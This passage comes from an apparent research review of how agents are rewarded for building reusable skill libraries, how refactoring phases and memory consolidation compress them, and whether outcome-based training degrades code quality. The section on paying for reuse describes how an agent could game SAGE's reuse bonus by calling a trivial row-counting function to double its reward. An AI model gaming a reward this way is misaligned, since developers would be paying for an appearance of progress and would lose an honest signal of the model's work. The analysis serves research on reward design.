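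This reward measures added benefit, so an edit gets no reward on a question that GPT-4o would have answered correctly anyway. However, testing each edit on only one question makes the reward noisy. Suppose GPT-4o has an even chance of answering correctly whichever skill it reads. If it fails with the old skill, half of all useless edits will look like improvements. Training has to average out this noise, and it seems to do so to some extent, since average success was 3.1 points higher on one benchmark and 6.7 points higher on another with skills from Skill-α than with skills from the best other method.

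*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TrackRL, that makes a similar comparison without extra attempts. TrackRL randomly withholds each skill from some of the attempts in a GRPO group. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts with a skill and one of three without it, the estimated benefit is 80% − 33%, or 47 percentage points. TrackRL combines these estimates over many tasks because a single group provides little evidence. Withholding each skill independently keeps a useless skill from getting credit just because it often appears beside a good one.

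TrackRL uses these estimates to decide which skills to keep, but doesn't reward the model that wrote the skills. *SkillScaffold* (2026) estimates a skill's value from past attempts with known results. It calculates whether the skill would make successful behaviour more likely or failed behaviour less likely. This takes less computation than running new attempts, but it can't show whether the agent would succeed in situations the past attempts never reached.

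### Crediting a skill before anyone uses it

Waiting for later tasks slows training and makes the reward a noisier measure of a skill's value. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by estimating a new skill's value from the current task. One model searches the library, chooses a skill, attempts the task and writes a new skill. All the rewards are based on whether the task succeeds.

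For each stored skill, Skill1 keeps a running average of the results on tasks for which the search returned it. The reward for writing a new skill is:

$$R^{\text{write}} = r - \hat{U}$$

where $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\hat{U}$ is the highest running average among the skills the search returned. If the best available skill has an average of 0.8, a success earns 0.2 and a failure earns −0.8. Shi and colleagues reason that an attempt which beats the library's usual result probably contains something worth storing.

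This is a substitute for cross-task credit, since Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the future outcome is unavailable during training. The agent writes the skill after the task ends, when $r$ is already fixed, so a clear, general skill earns the same reward as a useless one if both follow the same success. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so $\hat{U}$ cancels out and only success counts if every attempt at a task finds the same best skill. The running averages do reflect later tasks, but Skill1 uses them to train the choice of skills and to decide which ones to delete.

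Skill1 nevertheless solved 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO on the same model. Success fell to 94.9% without the reward for writing skills, 94.0% without the reward for choosing them, and 80.9% without a library. So an agent can benefit greatly from a skill library even if it isn't rewarded for how the skills it writes help later tasks. Shi and colleagues didn't test such a reward, so it might still help. The scores aren't comparable with those of SkillRise or SkillOS, which used different models.

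### Grouped tasks and short chains

Rewards based on later tasks work only if the later tasks are related to the earlier ones, and SAGE, SkillRise and SkillOS all arrange this in advance. SAGE takes both the earlier and the later task from one AppWorld scenario. SkillRise relies on labels that come with each environment, and leaves finding related tasks in an unsorted stream to future work. SkillOS partly automates the sorting for its mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro labels each problem with its concepts, methods and common mistakes, and software then groups problems that share some of these labels but are not near-duplicates.

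An agent in use can look for related tasks itself, though it may miss some. SAGE's main result assumes that the software is given each task's scenario. When SAGE instead fetched functions from tasks with similarly worded instructions, success on whole scenarios hardly changed, at 60.1%. Matching tasks this way is easy in AppWorld because instructions within a scenario are so alike. Searching for suitable functions directly gave 56.0%, so part of SAGE's advantage depended on finding the right functions.

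The chains are also short, with two tasks in SAGE, three in SkillRise and usually ten in SkillOS. A function that an agent needs once in twenty tasks would rarely earn a reward in them. Longer chains take more time and don't always help. When Wang and colleagues trained SAGE on chains of three tasks instead of two, success on whole scenarios fell from 60.7% to 54.8%, although the results of the longer chains varied more between tests. They suggest this happened partly because the agent writes most of the useful functions in the first task, so the later tasks mainly teach it to use them. They also suggest that the libraries in different runs grow less alike as the chain continues, which makes the runs harder to compare.

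The models trained with these methods are all small, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. A small trained curator can help a much stronger solver, as one did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody has yet shown whether the same rewards would help a leading model build better tools when it already writes good functions if prompted.

### Paying for reuse that nobody needs

SAGE's bonus depends on whether the agent uses an earlier function and then succeeds, not on whether the function helped. An agent could clean the first sales file by hand, write a trivial function that counts the rows, and call it on the second file. If it cleaned both files correctly, it would double its reward. The bonus for a single reuse is as large as the reward for completing a task, so it could strongly encourage this behavior. SAGE's prompt includes an instruction to write functions with several steps, but the reward formula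 doesn't enforce it.

Wang and colleagues don't report such padding. Agents trained with the bonus used skills much more often than agents trained on outcomes alone and took slightly fewer steps, so at least some of the extra use saved work. But the share of skill uses that ended in success was about the same. Zhu and colleagues left such bonuses out of TrackRL because they could teach an agent to rely on skills instead of completing the task.

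The bonus also doesn't depend on how widely useful a function is. In the version of SAGE for longer chains, the agent earns the same bonus for a task whether one later task or every later task uses its functions.

SkillRise and SkillOS base later-task credit on success, so they don't reward needless reuse, but they also don't reward a tool that only saves work. If the agent would clean every sales file correctly by hand, a function that saves 15,000 tokens per file can't raise the agent's success rate, so writing it brings no extra reward. SAGE would reward the function, but no more than it would reward the row counter.

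A developer who wanted to reward saving tokens could penalize the agent for every token it used over the whole chain. The row counter would then lower the reward. The cleaning function would raise the reward only in a chain of at least three files. With two files, it would save only as many tokens as it added, so training would not favor it.

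## Can a separate refactoring phase build the library?

A developer can also get general functions from an agent that has no incentive to write them. The agent solves each task in whatever way suits that task alone. Afterwards, a separate process searches the finished solutions for shared parts, turns them into functions and adds them to the library. Programmers call this refactoring, which means rewriting working code without changing what it does.

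An agent trained and scored on one sales file at a time may write a new script for each file. After five branches send files, five scripts may standardize dates in nearly the same way, and a separate refactoring phase can merge them into one function that takes the column name as an input. The agent's reward doesn't have to account for later files, because the refactoring phase has its own objective. But if the agent corrects the files by hand, it leaves no code to merge.

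### Compression as an objective

Many of these methods judge a library by how much it shortens the programs that already exist. They look for the library $L$ that minimizes

$$|L| + \sum_i |\pi_i^L|$$

where $|L|$ is the length of the library and $|\pi_i^L|$ is the length of program $i$ after rewriting it to use the library.

Suppose the same 12-token fragment appears $n$ times across several programs. Defining it as a function takes 14 tokens, and each call takes 2. Replacing every occurrence with a call therefore changes the total from $12n$ tokens to $14 + 2n$, which saves $10n - 14$ tokens.

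| Occurrences | Tokens before | Tokens after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 60 | 24 | 36 |

A function that fits only one program isn't worth defining. A very general one may not be either, because even if it fits everywhere, it may replace too little code each time.

As with the break-even count, the function needs two uses, because 14 / (12 − 2) is 1.4. But compression counts uses in programs the agent has already written, rather than in work it still has to do. Shortening five old scripts by 36 tokens saves no work by itself and is only evidence that later tasks will need the function too.

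### DreamCoder and Stitch

The approach is older than language-model agents. In 2020, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, described a system that alternates between solving problems and reorganizing its solutions. In its "wake" phase, it searches for a program $\rho_x$ that solves each task $x$:

$$\rho_x = \arg\max_{\rho} P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L]$$

For a task with examples of inputs and outputs, the first factor is 1 if the program gets them all right and 0 otherwise. The second is higher for programs that are shorter when written with the current library. The formula includes no other tasks, so the search does not favor code that would be useful for them.

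Other tasks come in during the first "sleep" phase, which chooses the library:

$$L = \arg\max_{L} P[L] \prod_x \max_{\rho \text{ refactors } \rho_x} P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L]$$

Taking negative logarithms turns these probabilities into lengths and gives the compression objective. In a second sleep phase, called dreaming, DreamCoder trains a small neural network to predict which functions a task needs. Half of the training problems are old tasks, and half come from random programs built from the library.

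Programs can share structure that isn't visible in their original code. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list may look different from one that subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder rewrites both to expose the part they share, which applies an operation to each item. This example had about $10^{14}$ possible rewrites, and DreamCoder calculated a compact representation of them in minutes.

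Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 text-editing problems and tested it on 108 others. Training raised the share of test problems it solved within ten minutes from 3.7% to 79.6% and cut its average search time from 235 seconds to 40. The library and the neural network both contributed to this gain, but across the domains tested, DreamCoder also solved more held-out tasks than versions that lacked one of its two sleep phases or stored whole solutions without compressing them. Training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

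Much of the difficulty was in searching through so many rewrites. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, which avoids that search by building the shared function directly. Stitch starts with an incomplete pattern, such as "3 plus something", and fills in the gap step by step, giving, for example, "3 plus the product of two inputs". Roughly, it looks for the pattern with the largest size multiplied by the number of places where it fits.

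When a pattern is made more specific, it can match only in places where it matched before. Stitch can therefore calculate the most that any completed version of a pattern could save, and drop the pattern if it has already found one that saves more. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory and produced libraries of similar quality.

### Functions that a language model can't read

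Stitch labels its functions with numbers, such as fn_42. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that these labels are a problem for a language model, which relies on names to work out what code does. In the LILO system, an early OpenAI code model writes programs, Stitch compresses them, and another model writes a name and description for each new function. The full version also runs a conventional program search. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

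| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Model with unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Model with documented functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO: model, search and documented functions | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Documenting the functions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the model still did no better with them than with no library. The full LILO system beat the same model and search without a library by less than one point in two domains and by 11 points in drawing, where LILO's runs had a standard deviation of 22 points.

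The library helped conventional search much more. Grand and colleagues froze each finished library and searched for solutions without a language model. The success rate rose from 0.9% with the basic operations to 41.1% with LILO's library in drawing, and from 22.0% to 64.3% in text editing. This suggests that a compressed library is most valuable to a solver with little prior knowledge. The generated documentation contained mistakes, such as describing a drawing function as doubling a length that stayed the same.

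### Refactoring in batches

DreamCoder, Stitch and LILO worked with small specialized languages, whereas ReGAL (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to refactor ordinary Python. ReGAL groups programs that answer similar questions and starts with the groups whose questions are shortest. For each batch, GPT-3.5 writes helper functions and new versions of the programs. ReGAL runs the new versions and compares their results with those of the originals. If a new version fails, GPT-3.5 tries again using the error messages. GPT-3.5 also periodically edits functions that fail some of their tests, and ReGAL deletes those that still fail too often.

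CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, then solved new problems with the library. Its accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.1% in drawing, from 42.8% to 68.9% on questions about dates, and from 18.8% to 26.9% in a game about crafting objects. On questions about tables, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.9%. The comparison model was given the same number of worked examples but no helper functions. The agents rarely called the helper functions unless the prompt first had them consider which ones might be relevant.

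The order of the batches and the chance to repair mistakes both mattered a great deal. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues shuffled the batches, accuracy on a separate set of drawing problems dropped from 55.0% to 36.3%. Without second attempts, accuracy on date problems dropped from 77.0% to 51.9%.

### Librarian and the choice of objective

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on larger programs in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*. Their method, Librarian, has a language model describe what each program does, then groups programs with similar descriptions. The descriptions are based on the code rather than the problem statement because two competition problems with similar stories may need different algorithms.

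Librarian takes three related programs at a time and retrieves any functions already in the library that might help. OpenAI's o4-mini then proposes eight different refactorings. Librarian discards any that make a program pass fewer tests than before, and picks the one with the lowest value of

$$-\log p(\mathcal{L}) - \sum_n \log p(\rho'_n \mid \mathcal{L})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the library, $\rho'_n$ is a rewritten program, and $p$ is the probability that a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, assigns to the text. This measure, called description length, differs from a token count because predictable code has a short description even if it uses more tokens. Kovačič and colleagues give the example of Perl golf, a game in which programmers write the shortest Perl program they can, with famously unreadable results.

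The researchers tested Librarian on MiniCode, a benchmark they built from competition programs and collections of AI-written software projects. On ten collections of 30 competition programs each, Librarian cut description length by 47% and token count by 34%. The rewritten programs passed 90.7% of their tests, about 6 percentage points more than the originals. Each collection's library had about ten functions, used an average of five times each, but 38% of the functions were used in only one program. Those functions may make that program easier to read, but there is no sign yet that other programs need them.

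Kovačič and colleagues ran Librarian with three different objectives to find out which leads to good design. The objectives were description length, token count and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the possible paths through a program. Minimizing description length also lowered the other two, but minimizing either of those did not reliably lower description length. Four judges, all authors of the paper, then compared pairs of refactorings for 19 cases without knowing the scores. Their preferences matched description length best, though token count was also a reasonable guide. Because the judges were authors, this is only slight evidence about what other programmers would prefer.

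A more useful test is whether the library helps with new problems. Kovačič and colleagues added their sampling and ranking to ReGAL and had GPT-3.5 solve the held-out tasks. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 69.9% in drawing and from 90.2% to 94.7% on dates. Choosing among several refactorings therefore seems worth the extra computation, at least on simple problems.

Coding agents did much worse at refactoring without Librarian. On the competition programs, Codex cut description length by 17%, but its programs passed only 74% of their tests. Claude Code's version was 7% longer than the original. On whole projects, agents made the code 1.2 to 9.1 times as long in every case reported. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it and then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. Kovačič and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct code is partly responsible,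 since the original projects already pass their tests. They didn't run Librarian on the projects, and the agents used 2025 models that are now several generations old.

### Compression inside training

In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add a compression penalty to reinforcement learning itself. Their method, ReuseRL, rewards the agent for solving tasks with sequences of actions that also occur in other successful attempts. It doesn't store functions for the agent to call.

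The software first translates each successful attempt into a sequence of broad action types, such as exploring or picking something up. It then combines types that often occur together into phrases of up to four, provided that adding a phrase shortens the description of all the successes as a whole. If $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a successful attempt earns

$$R = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{seg}}{T}$$

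where seg is the smallest number of phrases that make up the attempt, $T$ is the maximum number of steps, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Failed attempts have no penalty.

Suppose two successful attempts each take 8 steps out of a maximum of 40. One consists of two familiar four-step phrases, so its penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 2/40, or 0.05. The other contains no familiar phrases, so its penalty is 8/40, or 0.2. A penalty based on length alone would be 0.2 for both.

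The table gives success rates after training small models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. For ALFWorld, the household environment, each result is a majority vote over seven attempts. The buffer keeps successful attempts from earlier batches so there are more to search for phrases.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | Cooking game | Arithmetic game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
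| GRPO | 84.3 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 96.4 | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| ReuseRL without buffer | 93.6 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 68.9 |
| ReuseRL | 97.1 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |

In ALFWorld, nearly all the gain over GRPO came from taking fewer steps. ReuseRL beat the length penalty by one scene out of 140 in familiar settings and two out of 134 in new ones. The cooking game is better evidence for rewarding reuse, because the length penalty lowered success there. Some ingredients start out cooked even though the recipe says to cook them, and cooking them again burns them. Burned food accounted for 74% of failures with the length penalty and 3% with ReuseRL.

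The buffer helped in the arithmetic game, where removing it almost eliminated the gain over GRPO. It did some harm in the cooking game, because phrases from easy recipes displaced those that hard recipes needed.

ReuseRL gives an attempt more reward for resembling other successful ones, and no credit for later results. A developer could therefore use it to encourage reusable habits while still ending each episode when its task ends. But the experiments don't show whether this reward would lead an agent to write better tools. People also have to define the action types, of which there were between 5 and 26 for each environment. SkillOS uses compression only as a small bonus for keeping its library short.

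### Consolidation between sessions

In 2026, researchers and companies applied the same division of work to agents' written notes and skills. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write notes after each session and another, the consolidator, to reorganize them every eight or ten sessions. The consolidator reads the new notes and older ones that the agent has recently retrieved, and it can check the records of the original sessions. It then writes a replacement set, and anything it leaves out disappears from the notes the agent uses.

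Reinforcement learning trains only the consolidator. The agent that solves the tasks stays the same and gets no credit for later tasks. The consolidator's reward is the agent's average performance on other tasks with the new notes, plus a bonus based on how much that average drops when the software hides some of the notes at random. Hiding one of two duplicates makes no difference, so duplicates earn no bonus. This reward measures usefulness on other tasks directly, while compression only estimates it from past solutions.

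On ScienceWorld, the simulated science experiments, the agent solved 28.7% of tasks without memory and 41.1% with Auto-Dreamer. The best other method reached 34.1% and stored about 12 times as much text. Auto-Dreamer's lead was much smaller on two environments it wasn't trained on, with 60.2% against 58.4% on ALFWorld and 52.3% against 52.0% on WebArena.

Even an untrained consolidator made the notes 6 to 11 times shorter than they would have been without one. Training mainly improved the choice of what to keep, adding 9.7 points on ScienceWorld, 5.7 on WebArena and 1.0 on ALFWorld. On ScienceWorld, consolidating after every ten sessions worked better than after every session or every 20, probably because one session gives too little evidence of a pattern and 20 give the consolidator too much to sort through.

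Generalizing sometimes removed details the agent needed. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp on a different desk. The trained consolidator had replaced notes about locations with general advice on examining objects, and the agent kept looking at the wrong desk.

Anthropic sells a similar service for its hosted agents, called "dreaming", which it announced at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). According to the feature's documentation, Anthropic's *Dreams*, Claude reads an existing store of memories and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding patterns it found. By default this leaves the original unchanged, so a user can compare the two and discard the new one, but Anthropic also offers a setting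 that overwrites the original.

The results are memories, which can include working methods. The documentation describes no step that tests these memories on tasks. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, after its agents began to remember ways around problems with particular file types and tools. It doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the result means for other users.

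This kind of process can correct errors as well as remove duplicates because it goes back to the original records. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a test in which Claude was playing a Pokémon game and noted the wrong location for a building. The note repeatedly led it into the same trap. During dreaming, Claude checked the note against the game log and corrected it, and it later got past that part of the game.

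In June 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a background process also called "dreaming", but it collects facts about users, not skills, according to *ChatGPT Now Builds Better Memory by ‘Dreaming’ Between Chats* (Torres, 2026). *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) argues that a model should alternate between using new information and consolidating it in the model itself.

### Relying on old solutions and old tests

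A refactoring phase can draw only on completed tasks. If five branches wrote dates in words and the next ten write them in numbers, a function that shortened the first five scripts may be no use for the rest. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested such a change by having ReGAL's agent craft types of objects that were missing from the training problems. It solved 11.4% of these tasks, compared with 7.8% without the library. Deleting functions that failed on 20 new examples raised this to 14.9%, and a full round of refactoring on those examples raised it to 17.2%. The test had only 76 tasks, but the results suggest that a library needs more maintenance when the work changes.

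The phase can also introduce errors. Stitch replaces only code that matches a pattern, and the replacement keeps the program's meaning. A language model rewrites code more freely, so methods like Librarian depend on tests to catch mistakes. MiniCode's competition programs have only about ten tests each. Suppose the merged date function reads 03/04/26 as 4 March, but one branch uses it to mean 3 April. If no test contains an ambiguous date, the function passes, and a mistake that was limited to one script can now affect every branch.

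A separate refactoring phase also costs money. Anthropic charges for dreaming by the token, and the cost rises roughly with the number and length of the sessions. Until the phase runs, the agent keeps writing one-off code, and duplicates can build up in projects that agents extend repeatedly.

In the earlier sales-file example, a one-off script takes 10,000 tokens per file, while the general function takes 30,000 to build and 5,000 per use. If refactoring happens after three files, the scripts for those files take 30,000 tokens, building the function takes 30,000, and using it on the other seven files takes 35,000. The total for ten files is 95,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 for scripts alone and 80,000 for building the function at the start. If having three working scripts halved the tokens needed to write the function, the total with refactoring would also be 80,000.

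## Does training on task outcomes erode the quality of model-written code?

Some researchers suspect that training makes an agent's everyday code worse, which would give a refactoring phase more to repair. Coding agents usually learn from a reward for passing tests, and *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding them only when every test passes as a standard recipe. Tests check what a program does, but not whether the same date-parsing code appears in five places or how hard it would be to add a new date format. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) says that unit tests cover only a thin layer of what a user intends. Training might therefore let the structure of the code drift, or even make it worse where a shortcut helps an attempt to pass.

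This suspicion combines three claims: that model-written code is poor, that it gets worse as agents extend it, and that reinforcement learning is the cause. Each needs its own evidence. For example, a model could write badly structured code because it was trained on a lot of similar code, rather than because of how it was rewarded.

### Whether people would accept the code

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes. The models wrote these changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, they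 would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Poor style was only one of their reasons, as some changes broke other code or failed to fix the issue. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Duplication is more relevant to skill libraries. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) studied 617 pull requests (proposed changes) to one project, crewAI. They compared the embedding of each new function with those of the functions already in the project and scored each pull request by its closest match. The average similarity score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Across a larger set of projects, ordinary measures such as lines added hardly differed, and reviewers responded slightly more positively to agents'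 work than to people's. So the agents seem to have duplicated existing functions without much objection from reviewers. But a pull request that adds many functions has more chances of a close match, and one project may not be typical.

Other studies of pull requests find less of a difference. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that projects merged 57% of agents' performance improvements and 65% of people's. It found no significant difference between the two on three measures of maintainability, though agents had more extreme cases. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes much of the revision of agents' work to project conventions that nobody had told the agent about. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 proposed fixes and lists failing tests, incomplete fixes and timing among the common reasons that fixes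 weren't merged.

The best evidence against the idea that agents' code is bloated comes from Microsoft's *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026). It examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 current models, undoing one block of changes at a time and counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. A stricter check put agents 4.5 points behind, but it favours developers because it also counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch.

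An unneeded block can still be useful. If a function for the sales files could handle a date format that no test contained, Goel and colleagues' method would count that part as unneeded, although the next file might need it. A block can also be essential to the tests but duplicate a function that exists elsewhere.

### Whether an agent can build on the code

A more direct test of quality is to have someone change the code later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed tests of the original behaviour. The same agent then worked on a further issue twice, starting once from the human code and once from its own.

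Across four models and four benchmarks, the agent solved fewer issues when it started from its own code than from human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%. It did better on its own code in three comparisons and equally well in one. Refactoring tasks had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes. Patel and colleagues ran each case once, and some comparisons are small (one benchmark had only 16 issues on which all four models could be compared). The models may also have seen the human-written code during training, which would make it easier to work with.

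Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted which cases went wrong better than standard measures of complexity and length, which mostly failed to. In the sales example, two cleaning functions could pass the same tests even if one silently skipped rows it couldn't read. An agent that later added a currency column might never notice the missing rows.

### SlopCodeBench: extending the same program again and again

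Patel and colleagues' agents made only one further change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them two to seven times. The benchmark, first released in March 2026, has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections and then three further languages. An agent that starts by writing Python-specific code throughout the program has to rewrite much of it later.

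The agent sees a description of what the program should do, but no tests and no suggested design. At each new checkpoint it gets its old code without the conversation that produced it, so it has to work out its earlier decisions from the code.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complicated. Each function $f$ has a mass:

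$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

CC is cyclomatic complexity (the number of possible paths), and SLOC is the number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\ \text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_f \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program that processes sales files has one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, giving that function a mass of 200. The program also has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4, 25 lines and a mass of 20. Erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent handles a new branch's files by adding cases to the large function until it has a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 200/440, or 0.45.

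The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate code elsewhere in the program or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

No agent passed every test for an entire problem. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all tests, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end it read seven command-line options, each with its own pair of nearly identical branches that the model never replaced with a helper function. Such a helper would have saved more work than it took to write, even within that one program.

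For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the repositories. The repositories' popularity made little difference to their scores. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the repositories, so agents' code isn't the only code that declines, but it declined about five times as fast per step. That ratio is hard to interpret because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, while a step between two sampled commits in a mature project may involve far more or far less work.

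There is some evidence of the same decline outside benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a study of GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but code complexity and warnings from code-checking programs rose and stayed higher.

A high erosion score doesn't reliably predict that the next change will fail. Its correlation was −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.17 with the cost of that checkpoint. Line count correlated more strongly with both, at −0.21 and 0.50. As in Patel and colleagues' study, these formulas only loosely capture what makes code hard to extend.

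### Prompts, newer models and effort

In their basic prompt, Orlanski and colleagues tell the agent to solve the specification completely and say that this is all it needs to do. They also tried a prompt that lists wasteful patterns to avoid. The table compares the two prompts, and its last columns give the percentage of checkpoints fully solved.

| Model | Erosion, basic | Erosion, quality prompt | Verbosity, basic | Verbosity, quality prompt | Solved, basic | Solved, quality prompt |
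|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8 | 9.2 |

When the prompt included one paragraph of advice, two of the models wrote code that was less eroded than the average human repository. So these models can write much better-structured code than they do by default. But the code mostly still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish. A prompt that asked for a written plan first had a smaller effect, and the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

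Newer models have made more progress on verbosity than on erosion. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra at its highest listed effort has a verbosity of 0.16, below the human average. Its erosion is 0.56, and the other recent models range from 0.47 to 0.79. Erosion is lower at higher effort. Claude Opus 5.5's score falls from 0.70 at medium effort ($0.99 per checkpoint) to 0.50 at very high effort ($4.17). GPT-6 Astra shows a similar fall, but GPT-6 Sol improves only slightly. Some of the poor structure may therefore come from models saving work on the current checkpoint, which they could easily learn to do from a penalty on length.

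### The missing comparison

None of this shows that reinforcement learning made the code worse. As an earlier section explained, a reward for success alone neither consistently encourages nor discourages general code, and a length penalty can discourage it. There seems to be no published study that measures the effect of these incentives by training a model only to pass tests and checking whether its code became harder to extend. Kadam's review of 628 studies of techniques for better code mentions two ways in which training is known to make a model's answers longer, one of them a bias in GRPO, and notes that nobody has directly studied how either affects code quality.

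Comparisons between models give conflicting hints. If training on outcomes raised success rates but worsened code structure, the models that solve the most tasks might also write the highest share of unnecessary code. Goel and colleagues found such a correlation on 113 longer tasks (−0.59 between the share of tasks solved and the share of code that was needed), but almost none on SWE-bench Verified (−0.10). Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that maintainability rose with capability. In METR's study, code quality mostly improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also differ in size, data and many other ways, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward.

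Leading models may also have learned from more than tests. Cursor's reward for Composer 2 takes software engineering principles into account. According to *CodeTaste* (2026), OpenAI reports training its models on large refactoring tasks. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes SWE-RL, a method that rewards similarity to the human developer's patch. This would pass on the developer's habits, good or bad.

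### Paying for quality directly

The closest experiment adds a reward for quality. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without such a reward. A program looks for faults such as unused code, excessive complexity and security risks, and weights them by severity. If the weights add up to $W$, the quality score is

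$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

and the total reward is

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

With the extra reward, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.88 for quality and 0.69 for correctness on new problems, compared with 0.77 and 0.57 without it. Human judges, who didn't know which model had written which program, preferred the program from the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs. The other two models also improved in quality, but correctness fell from 0.31 to 0.22 for the smallest, OLMo 2 1B.

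This is good evidence that training on tests alone leaves room to improve code quality, but it doesn't show erosion. Robeyns and Aitchison compare two trained models with each other, and the one trained only on tests may have written code that was no better before that training. The problems were also short and separate, so the reward could favour tidy functions but couldn't measure whether the model would reuse them.

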